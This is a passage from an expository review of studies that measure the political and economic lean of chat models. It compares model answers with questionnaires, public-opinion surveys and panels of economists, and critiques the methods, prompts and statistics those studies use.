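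Brandl and her colleagues also asked chatbots to recommend a party to fictitious voters constructed from real candidates' answers. The chatbots favoured the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates, and Liberal Alliance, which wants lower taxes and a smaller state. Some never suggested the Conservatives or Venstre, the traditional liberal party, as a first choice. In Germany, Atkinson and Saproza (2026, *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*) also found no consistent lean to the left. The model they tested recommended the AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW, another left-wing party. So a model's own answers to policy statements are a poor guide to the parties it will recommend. Brandl points out that most chatbots have learned mainly from English-language sources, and it is unclear how much they know about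 Danish politics.

The form of the statement may also matter. Swiss voters decide on concrete laws in referendums and can use Smartvote, a voting advice application, before elections. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested nine models on both and found them progressive on the questionnaire but closer to the centre when they voted on actual proposals. However, two of the nine voted no on 83 to 94 per cent of the referendums, whichever side the proposal came from, and rejecting nearly everything makes a model look centrist even if it has no centrist views.

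### How much depends on the prompt

The opposite habit, agreeing with too much, is a problem for the Political Compass. On a plain reading of the 14 propositions in its economic section, agreement is the left-wing answer to nine and the right-wing answer to five. A model that tends to agree will therefore score further left on this section, whatever the propositions say. Hartmann and his co-authors saw a hint of this when they gave GPT-3.5 a version of the test with the propositions negated. The model still scored as left-wing and libertarian, but much closer to the centre.

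Röttger and colleagues provide the most thorough evidence on prompts. They first gave ten models the four answer options without telling them to choose one. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral, gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions. Of 100 invalid responses the researchers read, only 6 were refusals, while 63 gave arguments for both sides. The Political Compass cannot score a response that argues both sides, although this may well be the best way to answer a disputed economic question.

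Prompts meant to force the models to choose ranged from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The two versions of GPT-4 still gave few valid answers or none. The Llama models complied with simple instructions but stopped when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. A forced test therefore describes some models better than others, and it may be least accurate for those that most strongly avoid taking sides.

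Small changes in prompt wording had large effects on economic scores. With forced choice, changing "What is your perspective on the following proposition" to "How do you perceive the following proposition" moved Mistral's score from −3.6 to −6.0. GPT-3.5's score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 when "How do you perceive" became "State your opinion on". These shifts of 2.4 and 1.7 points are about what one would expect from reversing two economic answers. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral to 14. But both models scored on the economic left with every wording.

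When Röttger and colleagues asked for a short text instead of a choice from the list, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched in the opposite direction on any proposition. Of the changes that affected the economic scale, 66.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 70.0 per cent for Mistral were towards the market.

This is weak evidence that the models are more market-oriented when they write freely, because the numbers are small. The percentages and totals fit 4 of 6 economic propositions for GPT-3.5 and 7 of 10 for Mistral. These shares are also close to the share of left-wing statements in the economic section (9 of 14, or 64 per cent). If a model became less agreeable for reasons unrelated to economics, roughly two-thirds of its changed answers would therefore move right. The more cautious conclusion is that forced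 choice encouraged the models to agree, which made them look more left-wing on economics than they otherwise would have.

### A questionnaire with reversed statements

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove these faults in *Only a Little to the Left*. They added political statements from the World Values Survey and the related European Values Study, which social scientists have developed and documented over decades, and compared the results with those from the Political Compass. Two of the researchers labelled each statement as left or right and as economic or cultural. The team also created a reworded version and a politically opposite version of every statement, and asked about all three versions in ten different ways. With 89 statements, 11 models and three runs, this produced 88,110 responses. Most were free text, which a classifier sorted into agreement, disagreement and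 neutral answers.

Their measure corrects for models that agree with everything:

**bias = ½ × [(agree − disagree on right-wing statements) − (agree − disagree on left-wing statements)]**

Each term is a share of the valid answers, so the result runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with 90 per cent of the statements on each side and disagrees with the rest scores ½ × (0.8 − 0.8) = 0. A model that agrees with 60 per cent of left-wing statements and 30 per cent of right-wing ones, and disagrees with the rest, scores ½ × (−0.4 − 0.2) = −0.3.

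A left lean remained after this correction. No model was clearly on the right. In all three model families that allowed a comparison, the versions trained to follow instructions were to the left of the versions without this training. GPT-4 was close to the centre. GPT-3.5 leaned left on both tests, but the Political Compass exaggerated its lean. The most left-leaning models were about halfway between the centre and the left edge of the scale.

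Faulborn and colleagues illustrate the effect of wording with two statements on welfare. GPT-3.5 agreed with the Political Compass statement that people who are able to work but refuse to "should not expect society's support", which counts as right-wing. It also agreed with the World Values Survey statement that government should take more responsibility for ensuring that everyone is provided for, which counts as left-wing. The researchers treat these as opposite responses to one topic, but the two are compatible, since many people want generous benefits with conditions. The example suggests that a single statement is a weak measure of someone's view on welfare, even if the model is perfectly consistent.

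The study has its own weaknesses. The researchers left out a third of the responses because the classifier could not label them confidently, and all the models date from 2023 or early 2024. The study also found little effect of model size, which appears to conflict with the results of Exler and colleagues. Both findings may be correct, since Faulborn and colleagues compared models with 7 billion parameters with others of 13 or 40 billion, and Exler and colleagues found the strongest lean at 70 billion.

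### What is left of the economic lean

The corrections affect the economic and social scales somewhat differently.

| | Economic | Social or cultural |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's score with two wordings of the question (Röttger and colleagues) | −1.5 and −3.2 | −1.9 and −4.4 |
| Mistral's score with two wordings of the question (Röttger and colleagues) | −3.6 and −6.0 | −5.2 and −3.5 |
| GPT-3.5's changed answers when writing freely (Röttger and colleagues) | 66.6% towards the market | 84.6% towards libertarian |
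| Mistral's changed answers when writing freely (Röttger and colleagues) | 70.0% towards the market | 69.2% towards libertarian |
| Agreement between the Political Compass and the World Values Survey on the ranking of models, where 1 is perfect (Faulborn and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Letting the models write freely made their already libertarian social scores more libertarian, but moved their economic scores back towards zero. Forced choice therefore explains more of the economic lean than of the social one. The last row suggests that the ranking of models is at least as stable on economics as on culture, although the difference is slight. The 11 models form 55 pairs, and the figures mean that the two questionnaires put about 47 of them in the same order on economics and about 44 on culture.

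The evidence for the direction of the economic lean is stronger than the evidence for its size. Faulborn and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions leaned about equally far left on economic and cultural statements. The lean remained when statements were reversed and prompts varied, so a tendency to agree can't explain it. But an economic score of −5 on the Political Compass is not a reliable measurement, because changing the prompt has moved the same version of GPT-3.5 by about five points. There is less evidence on the newest models. The Danish study suggests that a general lean was still present in early 2026, but it doesn't show how much of that lean was economic.

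Even a perfectly stable score would not show how unusual a model's views are. The Political Compass moves a model to the left if it strongly disagrees that the rich are too highly taxed, whether 10 or 90 per cent of the public would give the same answer and whether or not most economists would. Party-matching tests have a similar limitation, because parties often differ from their voters on particular policies. A model that answers like the Danish Social Democrats could be to the left or the right of the average Dane on taxes. To find out, researchers have to ask people the same question.

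## Comparisons with surveys of the general public

ChatGPT's answers usually favour government intervention more than the public's answers to the same economic questions, but the size of the gap depends on the subject. Compared with respondents to a large European survey, ChatGPT expressed much more support for taxing fossil fuels, somewhat more for reducing income differences, and no more for public child care. Most other comparisons report a single score for all political topics, so they give little information about economic views. Newer models have since replaced those tested in these studies.

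### Measuring the distance from public opinion

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, developed a measure that compares a model's whole spread of answers with the public's. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys of Pew's American Trends Panel. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer, set refusals aside, and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to one.

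The measure numbers the answers in order and asks how far one distribution has to move to become the other. Moving all of the probability by one step, for example from "a great deal" to "a fair amount", counts as a distance of 1. The method always uses the cheapest set of moves, and statisticians call the result the 1-Wasserstein distance. The score is then:

**score = average over questions of (1 − distance / (N − 1))**

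N is the number of answer options, so N − 1 is the largest possible distance. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical. A score of 0 means everyone in the public chose the answer at one end of the scale and the model put all its probability on the other end.

One item asks how much "not enough regulation of major corporations" contributes to economic inequality in the United States. The table compares four imaginary models with an imaginary public.

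| | A great deal (%) | A fair amount (%) | Not too much (%) | Not at all (%) | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 30 | 35 | 25 | 10 | – | – |
| Model A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| Model B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Model C | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Model D | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.35 | 0.88 |

Matching the public's answers requires moving 35 per cent of Model A's answers by one step, 25 per cent by two and 10 per cent by three. The distance is 0.35 + 0.50 + 0.30 = 1.15, and the score is 1 − 1.15 / 3 ≈ 0.62.

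Model B always gives the public's most common answer, yet it scores lower than Model C, which blames weak regulation more than the public does. Model D picks answers at random and scores highest. The score therefore rewards a model for spreading its answers as well as for agreeing with the public. A low score also doesn't show which way a model leans, since a model can lose points by being too market-oriented or too intervention-oriented.

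### What the American comparison found

None of the nine models matched the American public well. Santurkar and colleagues divided the survey respondents into 60 demographic groups, and every group was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

Training with human feedback made OpenAI's models less representative. In a version of the test with the answers shuffled, the untuned model davinci scored 0.80 and text-davinci-003, the most recent tuned model, scored 0.68. The highest score, 0.81, went to ada, by far the smallest of the untuned models. This is more likely because weak models spread their answers widely, like Model D, than because ada had learned the most about American opinion.

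Santurkar and colleagues compared the models with political groups to find out which way the models leaned. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 for similarity to liberals and 0.66 for similarity to people who called themselves very conservative. The untuned models were generally closest to moderates and people on low incomes, while OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberals and people with high incomes.

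These scores pool all the topics, and only 94 of the 1,498 questions were about the economy and inequality. The rest covered subjects such as guns, privacy, family life and science. A model's general lean may also not hold on every topic. For example, text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion. So the pooled scores do not show whether any model was to the left of the public on taxes or regulation.

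### ChatGPT and the European Social Survey

The European Social Survey interviews people face to face across Europe every two years. In *Unveiling Biases in AI*, Becchetti and Solferino (2025) asked ChatGPT 16 of the survey's questions, 30 times each, and compared the answers with data from about 350,000 respondents. Their appendix lists the share of respondents who chose each answer, so readers can calculate the public's average on individual economic questions.

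| Item | Scale | ChatGPT's average | Public's average | Gap (% of scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government should reduce differences in income levels | 1 (agree strongly) to 5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 10 |
| A society is fair when income and wealth are equally distributed | 1 (agree strongly) to 5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 19 |
| A society is fair when it takes care of the poor | 1 (agree strongly) to 5 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 21 |
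| Increase taxes on fossil fuels | 1 (strongly in favour) to 5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 49 |
| Subsidise renewable energy | 1 (strongly in favour) to 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 26 |
| Ban the least efficient household appliances | 1 (strongly in favour) to 5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 30 |
| Government is responsible for health care for the sick | 0 to 10 (entirely) | 9.5 | 8.6 | 8 |
| Government is responsible for a decent standard of living for the old | 0 to 10 (entirely) | 9.4 | 8.3 | 10 |
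| Government is responsible for child care for working parents | 0 to 10 (entirely) | 7.9 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Government is responsible for a job for everyone | 0 to 10 (entirely) | 7.1 | 6.8 | 3 |

(The appendix omits one of the answers to the item on jobs, so the public's average there is approximate.)

In Europe, 74 per cent of survey respondents agreed or agreed strongly that government should reduce income differences. ChatGPT also agreed, somewhat more strongly than the public. The comparison is inexact because, according to the wording in the appendix, ChatGPT had six possible answers, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", whereas the public had five, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". If all 30 runs used the six-answer version, the gap between ChatGPT and the public would be about 13 per cent of the scale instead of 10.

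By far the largest gap is on fossil-fuel taxes. ChatGPT was close to "strongly in favour", while 43 per cent of the European public were against and only 32 per cent in favour. ChatGPT's answer is more typical of American economists, since most respondents to the American Economic Association's latest survey thought such taxes worth their cost.

Some of the survey data are also old. The questions on health care and jobs date from 2008 and the one on fossil-fuel taxes from 2016, and public opinion may have changed since.

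Becchetti and Solferino themselves measure bias differently. They first asked ChatGPT to place itself on the survey's left–right scale, and it chose a position a little left of centre. For each question, they then found the political groups whose average answer matched ChatGPT's and compared those groups' position with the one ChatGPT had chosen. On average, the matching groups were 2.8 points further left on an 11-point scale. The difference was about 4 points for environmental questions, which include the fossil-fuel tax, and 3.2 for inequality. For the size of government it was 0.2, which is not statistically different from zero.

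The lack of a gap on the size of government fits the table, where ChatGPT and the public are close on all four items. The larger figures probably exaggerate how extreme ChatGPT's answers are, because the method compares a single answer with group averages. People within every group disagree, so the group's average falls inside the scale, and an answer at the very end of the scale can match only the most extreme groups, if any. Thirty-four per cent of all respondents were strongly in favour of subsidising renewable energy, the same answer ChatGPT gave, although Becchetti and Solferino write that often only people on the extreme left share its views.

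### ChatGPT as an average American

In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) asked GPT-4 to complete Pew's Political Typology Quiz from the perspective of a hypothetical "average American". They repeated this 200 times, with the questions in random order, and compared the average answers with the real average from the 2021 Pew survey on which the quiz is based.

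They also calculated the average answers of left-wing and right-wing respondents. Respondents counted as left-wing if they rated Joe Biden at 70 or more out of 100 and Donald Trump at 15 or less, and as right-wing if they did the reverse. They rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1.

Motoki and colleagues then used a regression across 19 answers to measure how closely the real American average and GPT-4's "average American" tracked the left-wing average. When the left-wing average was higher by 1 on one question than on another, the real American average was higher by 0.45 and GPT-4's version by 0.75. The corresponding figures for the right-wing average were both close to zero (0.05 for real Americans and 0.06 for GPT-4). Motoki and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's average American is too far to the left.

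This result is uncertain because it is based on only 19 answers. The standard errors are 0.07 for real Americans and 0.16 for GPT-4. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.18, so a difference of 0.31 could be due to chance. The prompt tests how well GPT-4 can guess what Americans think. A model could guess badly and still give moderate answers when users ask for its own view.

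The regression pools answers across the quiz's political topics, which include the size of government, trade and corporate profits, but also race, religion, offensive speech and military power. It therefore gives no separate estimate of the gap on government, business or welfare.

Motoki and colleagues report results by topic for another test, in which GPT-4 wrote short essays from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. A language model then scored how similar the general essays were to the other two sets. On the size of government and public services, the general essays were much closer to the left-wing ones. On corporate profits they were equally close to both, and on trade there was no statistically significant difference. This suggests that GPT-4's economic lean depended on the topic. However, the test compares GPT-4's essays only with each other, so it doesn't measure how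 far they were from public opinion.

### Models that give the same answer every time

A chat model may give the same answer in every run, even though the public is always divided. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one answer. When they replaced each political group's answers with its most common answer to each question, the model closely matched liberals and moderates. It reproduced the prevailing views in these groups but not the disagreement within them. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of 99 per cent.

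In the European data, ChatGPT answered "strongly in favour" of renewable subsidies in all 30 runs, which gives it a score of 0.74 on Santurkar and colleagues' measure. A model that always gives the same answer could score at most 0.81 on this item, by choosing "somewhat in favour" every time. So about 70 per cent of ChatGPT's shortfall from a perfect score of 1 comes from giving the same answer every time, and the rest comes from that answer being more favourable to subsidies than the public's.

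On fossil-fuel taxes, ChatGPT scores 0.51, and the best possible score for a single repeated answer is 0.74. Lack of variation therefore explains just over half of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1, and the rest reflects actual disagreement with the public.

The same problem affects the regression on the typology quiz. Suppose 80 per cent of left-wing Americans and 55 per cent of all Americans say yes to one question, and 20 and 45 per cent say yes to another. Between the two questions, the left-wing average differs by 0.60 and the average for all Americans by 0.10, a slope of 0.17. A model that always gave the majority's answer would score 1 (yes) on the first and 0 (no) on the second, a slope of 1.67. It would look ten times as closely tied to the left as the public is, even though it matched the majority on both questions.

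A model asked to speak for the average American might well answer this way. It is unclear how much this affected GPT-4's result, because its answers were stable on some questions but varied widely on others, including trade.

### The choice of country

Researchers also have to choose which country's public to compare a model with. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared the answers of one of Anthropic's models with those of people in many countries, using 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. Their similarity measure resembles that of Santurkar and colleagues, except that neighbouring answers on a scale count as no closer than distant ones. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European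 and South American countries.

This result is also pooled, across questions on topics ranging from politics and technology to religion. One item still clearly shows the effect a change of country can have. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of only 1.35 per cent.

| Country | Public choosing "a strong economy" (%) | Gap from the model (percentage points) |
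|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2 | 40 |
| Turkey | 48.7 | 47 |
| Russia | 83.1 | 82 |

The gap is twice as large for Russia as for the United States, although the model's answer is the same. The two gaps also have different causes. A model that always sided with the American majority would never choose the economy and would still be 41 points from the American public, so the model's gap there comes from its lack of variation. In Russia, a model that always sided with the majority would be only 17 points away, so most of the 82-point gap is genuine disagreement. (The item says nothing about the economic axis, because people who want a strong economy can disagree about whether markets or governments will deliver it.)

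When Durmus and colleagues asked the questions in Russian, the model's answers were still closer to American, Canadian and some European opinion than to Russian opinion. Telling it to answer as someone from Russia moved its answers towards Russian opinion, but sometimes too far. For example, it gave a probability of 73.9 per cent to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31 per cent of Russians surveyed chose. GPT-4's answers as an "average American" may be exaggerated in the same way.

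The choice of country matters within Europe too. Becchetti and Solferino found a gap of 3.8 points in Switzerland between the position ChatGPT claimed and the position of people who gave similar answers. The gap in Croatia was 0.6 points, which is not statistically different from zero. These figures combine economic questions with others on the environment and gay rights, and Croatians answered only 14 of the 16 questions. The figures also depend on what people in each country mean by "left" and "right".

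The European averages in the earlier table hide such differences. Europeans are used to governments paying for much of their health care, so their average score for government responsibility is already 8.6 out of 10, and ChatGPT's 9.5 is only slightly higher. The gap would probably be larger in the United States.

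## Comparisons with surveys of economists

On most questions that Chicago Booth has asked its panel of economists, recent chat models choose the panel's most common answer or the one next to it. They also agree with each other much more than the economists do, almost never choose "strongly agree", and tend to express more confidence than their record justifies. It is harder to tell whether they side with market-oriented or intervention-oriented economists, because the largest study finds that their votes lean one way and their reasoning the other.

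### ChatGPT as an average economist

Coupé (2024) made an early comparison in *Revealed Preferences* by repeatedly asking ChatGPT questions from several surveys of economists. The paper cites, among other work, the American Economic Association surveys of 1990 and 2000 and Sapienza and Zingales's comparison of Booth's panel with the public.

Coupé calls ChatGPT 3.5 a "one-handed economist" because it had strong opinions. The phrase comes from a joke attributed to President Truman, who wanted a one-handed economist because his advisers kept saying "on the other hand". GPT-4o was much closer to an average economist. Similarly, Faulborn and colleagues found that GPT-4 was nearer to the centre than GPT-3.5 on political questionnaires.

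Coupé found little evidence that widespread use of GPT-4o could narrow the gap between public opinion and economists' views. One possible reason is that a model can answer like an average economist overall and still understate economists' agreement on questions where they are nearly unanimous. For example, "agree with proviso" is a typical answer to the AEA's statement on minimum wages, but it understates economists' opposition to tariffs. The gap between economists and the public also tends to be widest where economists are surest, so users of a model that hedged on those questions would learn least about economists' views where those views differ most from their own.

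GPT-4o resembled economists less on other subjects. It chose the financial advice in popular books about as often as the advice of professors, and it agreed with unconventional views about the economics profession more often than economists did.

*Ortho-Heterodox Biases and the Economist Algorithms of ChatGPT* reports how academic economists in Brazil rated ChatGPT's policy recommendations as orthodox (roughly, mainstream economics) or heterodox (schools of thought outside it). The economists disagreed on what the two words mean, so their ratings don't reliably show which kind of advice ChatGPT gives.

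### Fifteen models and the economists' panel

Gürdal and Torul's *Silicon Experts*, a working paper from Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, is much larger. It compares the answers of 15 models with 45,983 votes cast by 179 economists between November 2011 and January 2026. Of the 885 items, 759 came from Booth's US panel, most of the rest from its European panel, and 29 from a panel of finance experts. The paper tested one older and two more recent models from each of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek.

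Gürdal and Torul count a match when a model gives the modal vote, the answer that the most economists chose. The table shows six of the 15 models. Stated confidence is the average score out of 10, written as a percentage.

| | Matches the modal vote (%) | Within one step of it (%) | Stated confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 64.6 | 95.4 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6 | 96.4 | 67.4 |
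| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.2 | 94.0 | 80.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9 | 96.6 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 51.6 | 85.1 | 72.7 |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2 | 78.0 | 84.1 |
| Average panellist | 52.4 | – | 57.8 |

A match rate of about 60 per cent is higher than that of the economists themselves, who gave the modal vote 52.4 per cent of the time. Thirteen of the 15 models exceeded the economists' rate, even though each economist's own vote helps to decide which answer is modal.

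The figures in the middle column are less impressive than they look, because economists agree with most of Booth's statements. Someone who answered "agree" to every statement would be within one step of 82 per cent of the individual votes.

### How the models use the answer scale

The economists could answer "no opinion", which the models could not, and did so in 17.9 per cent of cases. The published comparison includes these cases in the economists' total, which lowers all their other percentages. The table below excludes them by dividing each of the other percentages by 0.821.

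| | Economists, as published (%) | Economists with an opinion (%) | Average of 15 models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1 | 16.0 | 0.1 |
| Agree | 33.3 | 40.6 | 59.9 |
| Uncertain | 21.0 | 25.6 | 12.5 |
| Disagree | 11.6 | 14.1 | 24.8 |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1 | 3.8 | 2.7 |

In the published figures, models choose "agree" nearly twice as often as economists. When abstentions are excluded and the two kinds of agreement are combined, the rates are almost the same, at 60 per cent for the models and 57 per cent for the economists. The larger differences are that the models disagree more often (28 against 18 per cent) and are uncertain less often.

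The models' lack of strong answers is mostly a lack of strong agreement. Among answers that agreed, 28 per cent of the economists' were strong, compared with about 0.2 per cent of the models'. Among answers that disagreed, the shares were 21 per cent and 10 per cent. Gürdal and Torul suggest that training with human feedback makes the models avoid strong positions. This may be right, but it does not explain why strong agreement fell so much more than strong disagreement. Because the models almost never answer "strongly agree", they miss nearly every item on which that is the modal vote, which helps to explain why so many of their misses are by a single step.

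Results also differed widely between companies, which the averages do not show. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was uncertain 33 per cent of the time, more often than the economists, while Grok 4.1 was uncertain less than 1 per cent of the time. Grok 4.1 also rejected 51 per cent of the statements, which largely explains its low match rate. Its predecessor, Grok 4, matched the economists' most common vote on 59 per cent of items.

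### Taxes, wages, trade and regulation

Gürdal and Torul sorted the items by field. The largest field was international economics, which includes trade, with 163 items. Public economics, which covers taxes and public spending, had 124, industrial organisation (competition and much of regulation) had 76, and labour had 56. The paper charts the spread of answers in these fields but gives no match rates for them.

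In international economics and macroeconomics, the models disagreed with about 28 per cent of statements, roughly double the economists' rate. This does not show that the models were more protectionist, because disagreement can be a free-trade answer, as when the statement is that a tariff would help American workers, or a protectionist one, as when it is that a trade agreement raised incomes. To learn anything about the economic axis, the researchers would have had to label each statement by the direction agreement implies.

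The widest gap was in health, education and welfare, the field closest to redistribution. Models chose "agree" for 72.4 per cent of these items and economists for 40.4 per cent. The gap in overall agreement must be smaller than 32 points, because the economists' figure excludes those who agreed strongly. Even so, models may be more likely than economists to endorse statements about social programmes. The same kind of labelling would show whether this tendency favours intervention.

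Gürdal and Torul used keywords to separate 134 normative items, which ask what should happen, from 751 factual ones. All 15 models matched the panel of economists less often on the normative items, with gaps ranging from 2.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku to 15.6 for Grok 3. This is consistent with the models sharing economists' predictions more than their values, but economists may also be more divided on normative items, which would lower any respondent's match rate.

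### Why models miss more often on disputed questions

The models matched the panel less often on items published after 2019. Gürdal and Torul show that disagreement among economists accounts for most of this decline. In their regression across 872 items, the models' average error grew slightly each year. After they controlled for how widely the economists' votes were spread and how many were uncertain, the yearly increase shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically different from zero.

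If the standard deviation of the economists' votes is half a step larger on one item than on another, and the share who are uncertain is 20 percentage points higher, the models' predicted error is about 0.4 of a step larger on the five-point scale (0.431 × 0.5 + 0.008 × 20 ≈ 0.38). But the regression explains only about 9 per cent of the variation in error, so most of that variation has other causes.

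Gürdal and Torul read the pattern as a sign that models depend on a clear consensus in their training data. Part of the pattern would occur with any respondent. If 40 per cent of economists agree with a statement, 35 per cent are uncertain and 25 per cent disagree, a panellist picked at random would differ from the most common answer 60 per cent of the time. The test would also mark "uncertain" as wrong here, although it is a reasonable answer.

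The panel's most common answer can also be wrong, as Gürdal and Torul acknowledge, and other evidence suggests that this matters. In *EconCausal* (2025), three economists predicting the results of published studies scored below the models on some tasks. Timing also complicates the comparison, because the panel votes on current topics about twice a month, according to the Economics Observatory, so its members judged the policies of 2012 using what was known at the time. The prompt gave the models no date, so a model's disagreement with an old vote may have reflected later evidence of how the policy turned out.

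The panel's votes and comments are online, so they may also have been in the models' training data. Gürdal and Torul tested this by comparing a model's errors on items published shortly before and shortly after its training data ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error jumped by 0.21 of a step at that date, as expected if it had memorized earlier answers. Claude 3 Haiku showed no significant jump. The researchers chose these two older models because enough polls had appeared since their training, so the test does not show how much the newer, higher-scoring models have memorized.

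### How alike the models are

On average, pairs of the 15 models gave the same answer to 69.4 per cent of items, compared with 39.1 per cent for pairs of economists. Models from the same company agreed only slightly more often (70.8 per cent) than models from different companies (69.2 per cent).

The models' narrower use of the scale explains part of this. If two models each chose answers at random in the proportions shown in the table above, they would agree about 44 per cent of the time, mainly because both would so often say "agree". Two economists choosing at random in their own proportions would agree about 28 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, subtracts this chance element:

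**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

The figure is about 0.46 for the models and 0.16 for the economists. The models' answers are therefore more alike than the economists', even after allowing for the models' tendency to answer "agree".

Gürdal and Torul divided the items into three groups by how much the economists disagreed. Even in the most disputed group, pairs of models agreed on 61.0 per cent of items, compared with 31.2 per cent for pairs of economists. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) found a similar pattern in macroeconomic forecasting, where GPT-4o's forecasts were far more uniform than those of human panels.

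Some of the uniformity comes from the set-up, because every model answered the same prompt at temperature zero. Economists differ in their specialisms and in how they interpret words such as "noticeably". Even so, someone who gets the same answer about a wealth tax from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini has learned less than someone who gets the same answer from three economists.

### Confidence on disputed questions

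The models' confidence averaged 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the economists. Every model's stated confidence was higher than the rate at which it matched the panel, by 4 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 39 for Grok 4.1.

These figures are calculated as if a confidence of 8 out of 10 meant an 80 per cent chance of giving the modal vote, but the models and economists were rating their confidence in their own answers. An economist can be sure of a minority view without expecting colleagues to share it, and the most confident economists matched the modal vote less often than those with moderate confidence. The finding that 13 of the 15 models were better calibrated than the economists on the study's main measure therefore means little.

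All five of the companies' leading models became less confident when economists disagreed more, but by very different amounts. If the standard deviation of the economists' votes rises by half a step, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence falls by about 1.3 points out of 10, and Grok 4.1's by about 0.4. A user who sees "confidence 8" from Grok 4.1 therefore learns little about whether the question is settled. Gürdal and Torul found the worst combination of high confidence and low match rates on disputed topics in finance and macroeconomics. On textbook trade theory, the models were confident and usually in line with the panel.

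On the third of items that divided economists most, Grok 4, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were more likely to match the panel when they were more confident. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, confidence made almost no difference.

### Whether the votes favour market-oriented economists

Economists sometimes call the market-oriented tradition associated with Chicago "freshwater" and the more interventionist tradition of the coastal universities "saltwater". Gürdal and Torul classed panellists at Chicago and the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, as freshwater, and those at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as saltwater. They estimated how much more often each model's answers matched the votes of these groups than the votes of economists at other institutions, comparing only votes on the same item.

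| Model | Chicago and Hoover (percentage points) | Harvard, MIT and Berkeley (percentage points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +3.78 | +1.85 | +1.93 |
| Grok 4.1 | +1.77 | +0.49 | +1.28 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | +2.24 | +1.04 | +1.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.61 | +1.33 | +0.28 |
| GPT-5.2 | +1.80 | +1.89 | −0.09 |

Gürdal and Torul call this a freshwater bias and report that it is statistically significant in 13 of the 15 models. But their test compares freshwater economists with those at other institutions, not with saltwater economists, and most of the models in the table also voted significantly more often with the saltwater group. The relevant measure for the economic axis is the difference between the two groups. If the two estimates are treated as independent, each difference has a standard error of 0.8 to 0.9 points, and only Claude's difference is more than twice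 its standard error.

The freshwater figure was higher for ten of the 15 models. If each model were equally likely to lean either way, ten or more would lean towards freshwater about 15 per cent of the time. The models' answers are also so similar that they amount to far fewer than 15 independent pieces of evidence.

Claude's tilt is small. If one freshwater and one saltwater economist had each voted on all 885 items, Claude would match the freshwater economist on about 17 more items than the saltwater one. The tilt may not be ideological, because an exact match depends on how strongly economists word their votes as well as on which side they take. All 15 models matched less confident economists more often than confident ones. Gürdal and Torul attribute this to confident economists holding minority views. A simpler explanation is that confident economists more often choose "strongly agree",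 which the models hardly ever choose. If freshwater economists chose it less often than saltwater ones, the models would match them more often even without sharing their politics.

An economist's university is also a rough guide to their views. Austan Goolsbee, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, would count as freshwater because he was at Chicago. The comparison also puts Princeton's and Yale's panellists in the same "other" group, although in Van Gunten and colleagues' analysis Princeton's lean towards intervention and Yale's towards the market.

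### Measuring the lean of a model's reasoning

Gürdal and Torul also analysed the one or two sentences of reasoning that came with each vote. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write five sample justifications for every item, one for each answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They then used an OpenAI model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content have similar numbers. The closer a model's reasoning is to one of the five samples, the larger the share that this answer receives:

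**share for answer k = exp(similarity to sample k / T) / sum over all five samples of exp(similarity / T)**

T works like the temperature setting for a model's choice of words. A low value puts almost all the weight on the closest sample, and Gürdal and Torul set it at 0.01. The similarities in this example are invented.

| Sample justification | Similarity | Share at T = 0.01 (%) | Share at T = 0.1 (%) |
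|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 0.50 | 0 | 10 |
| Disagree | 0.53 | 0 | 14 |
| Uncertain | 0.56 | 0 | 18 |
| Agree | 0.60 | 27 | 27 |
| Strongly agree | 0.61 | 73 | 30 |

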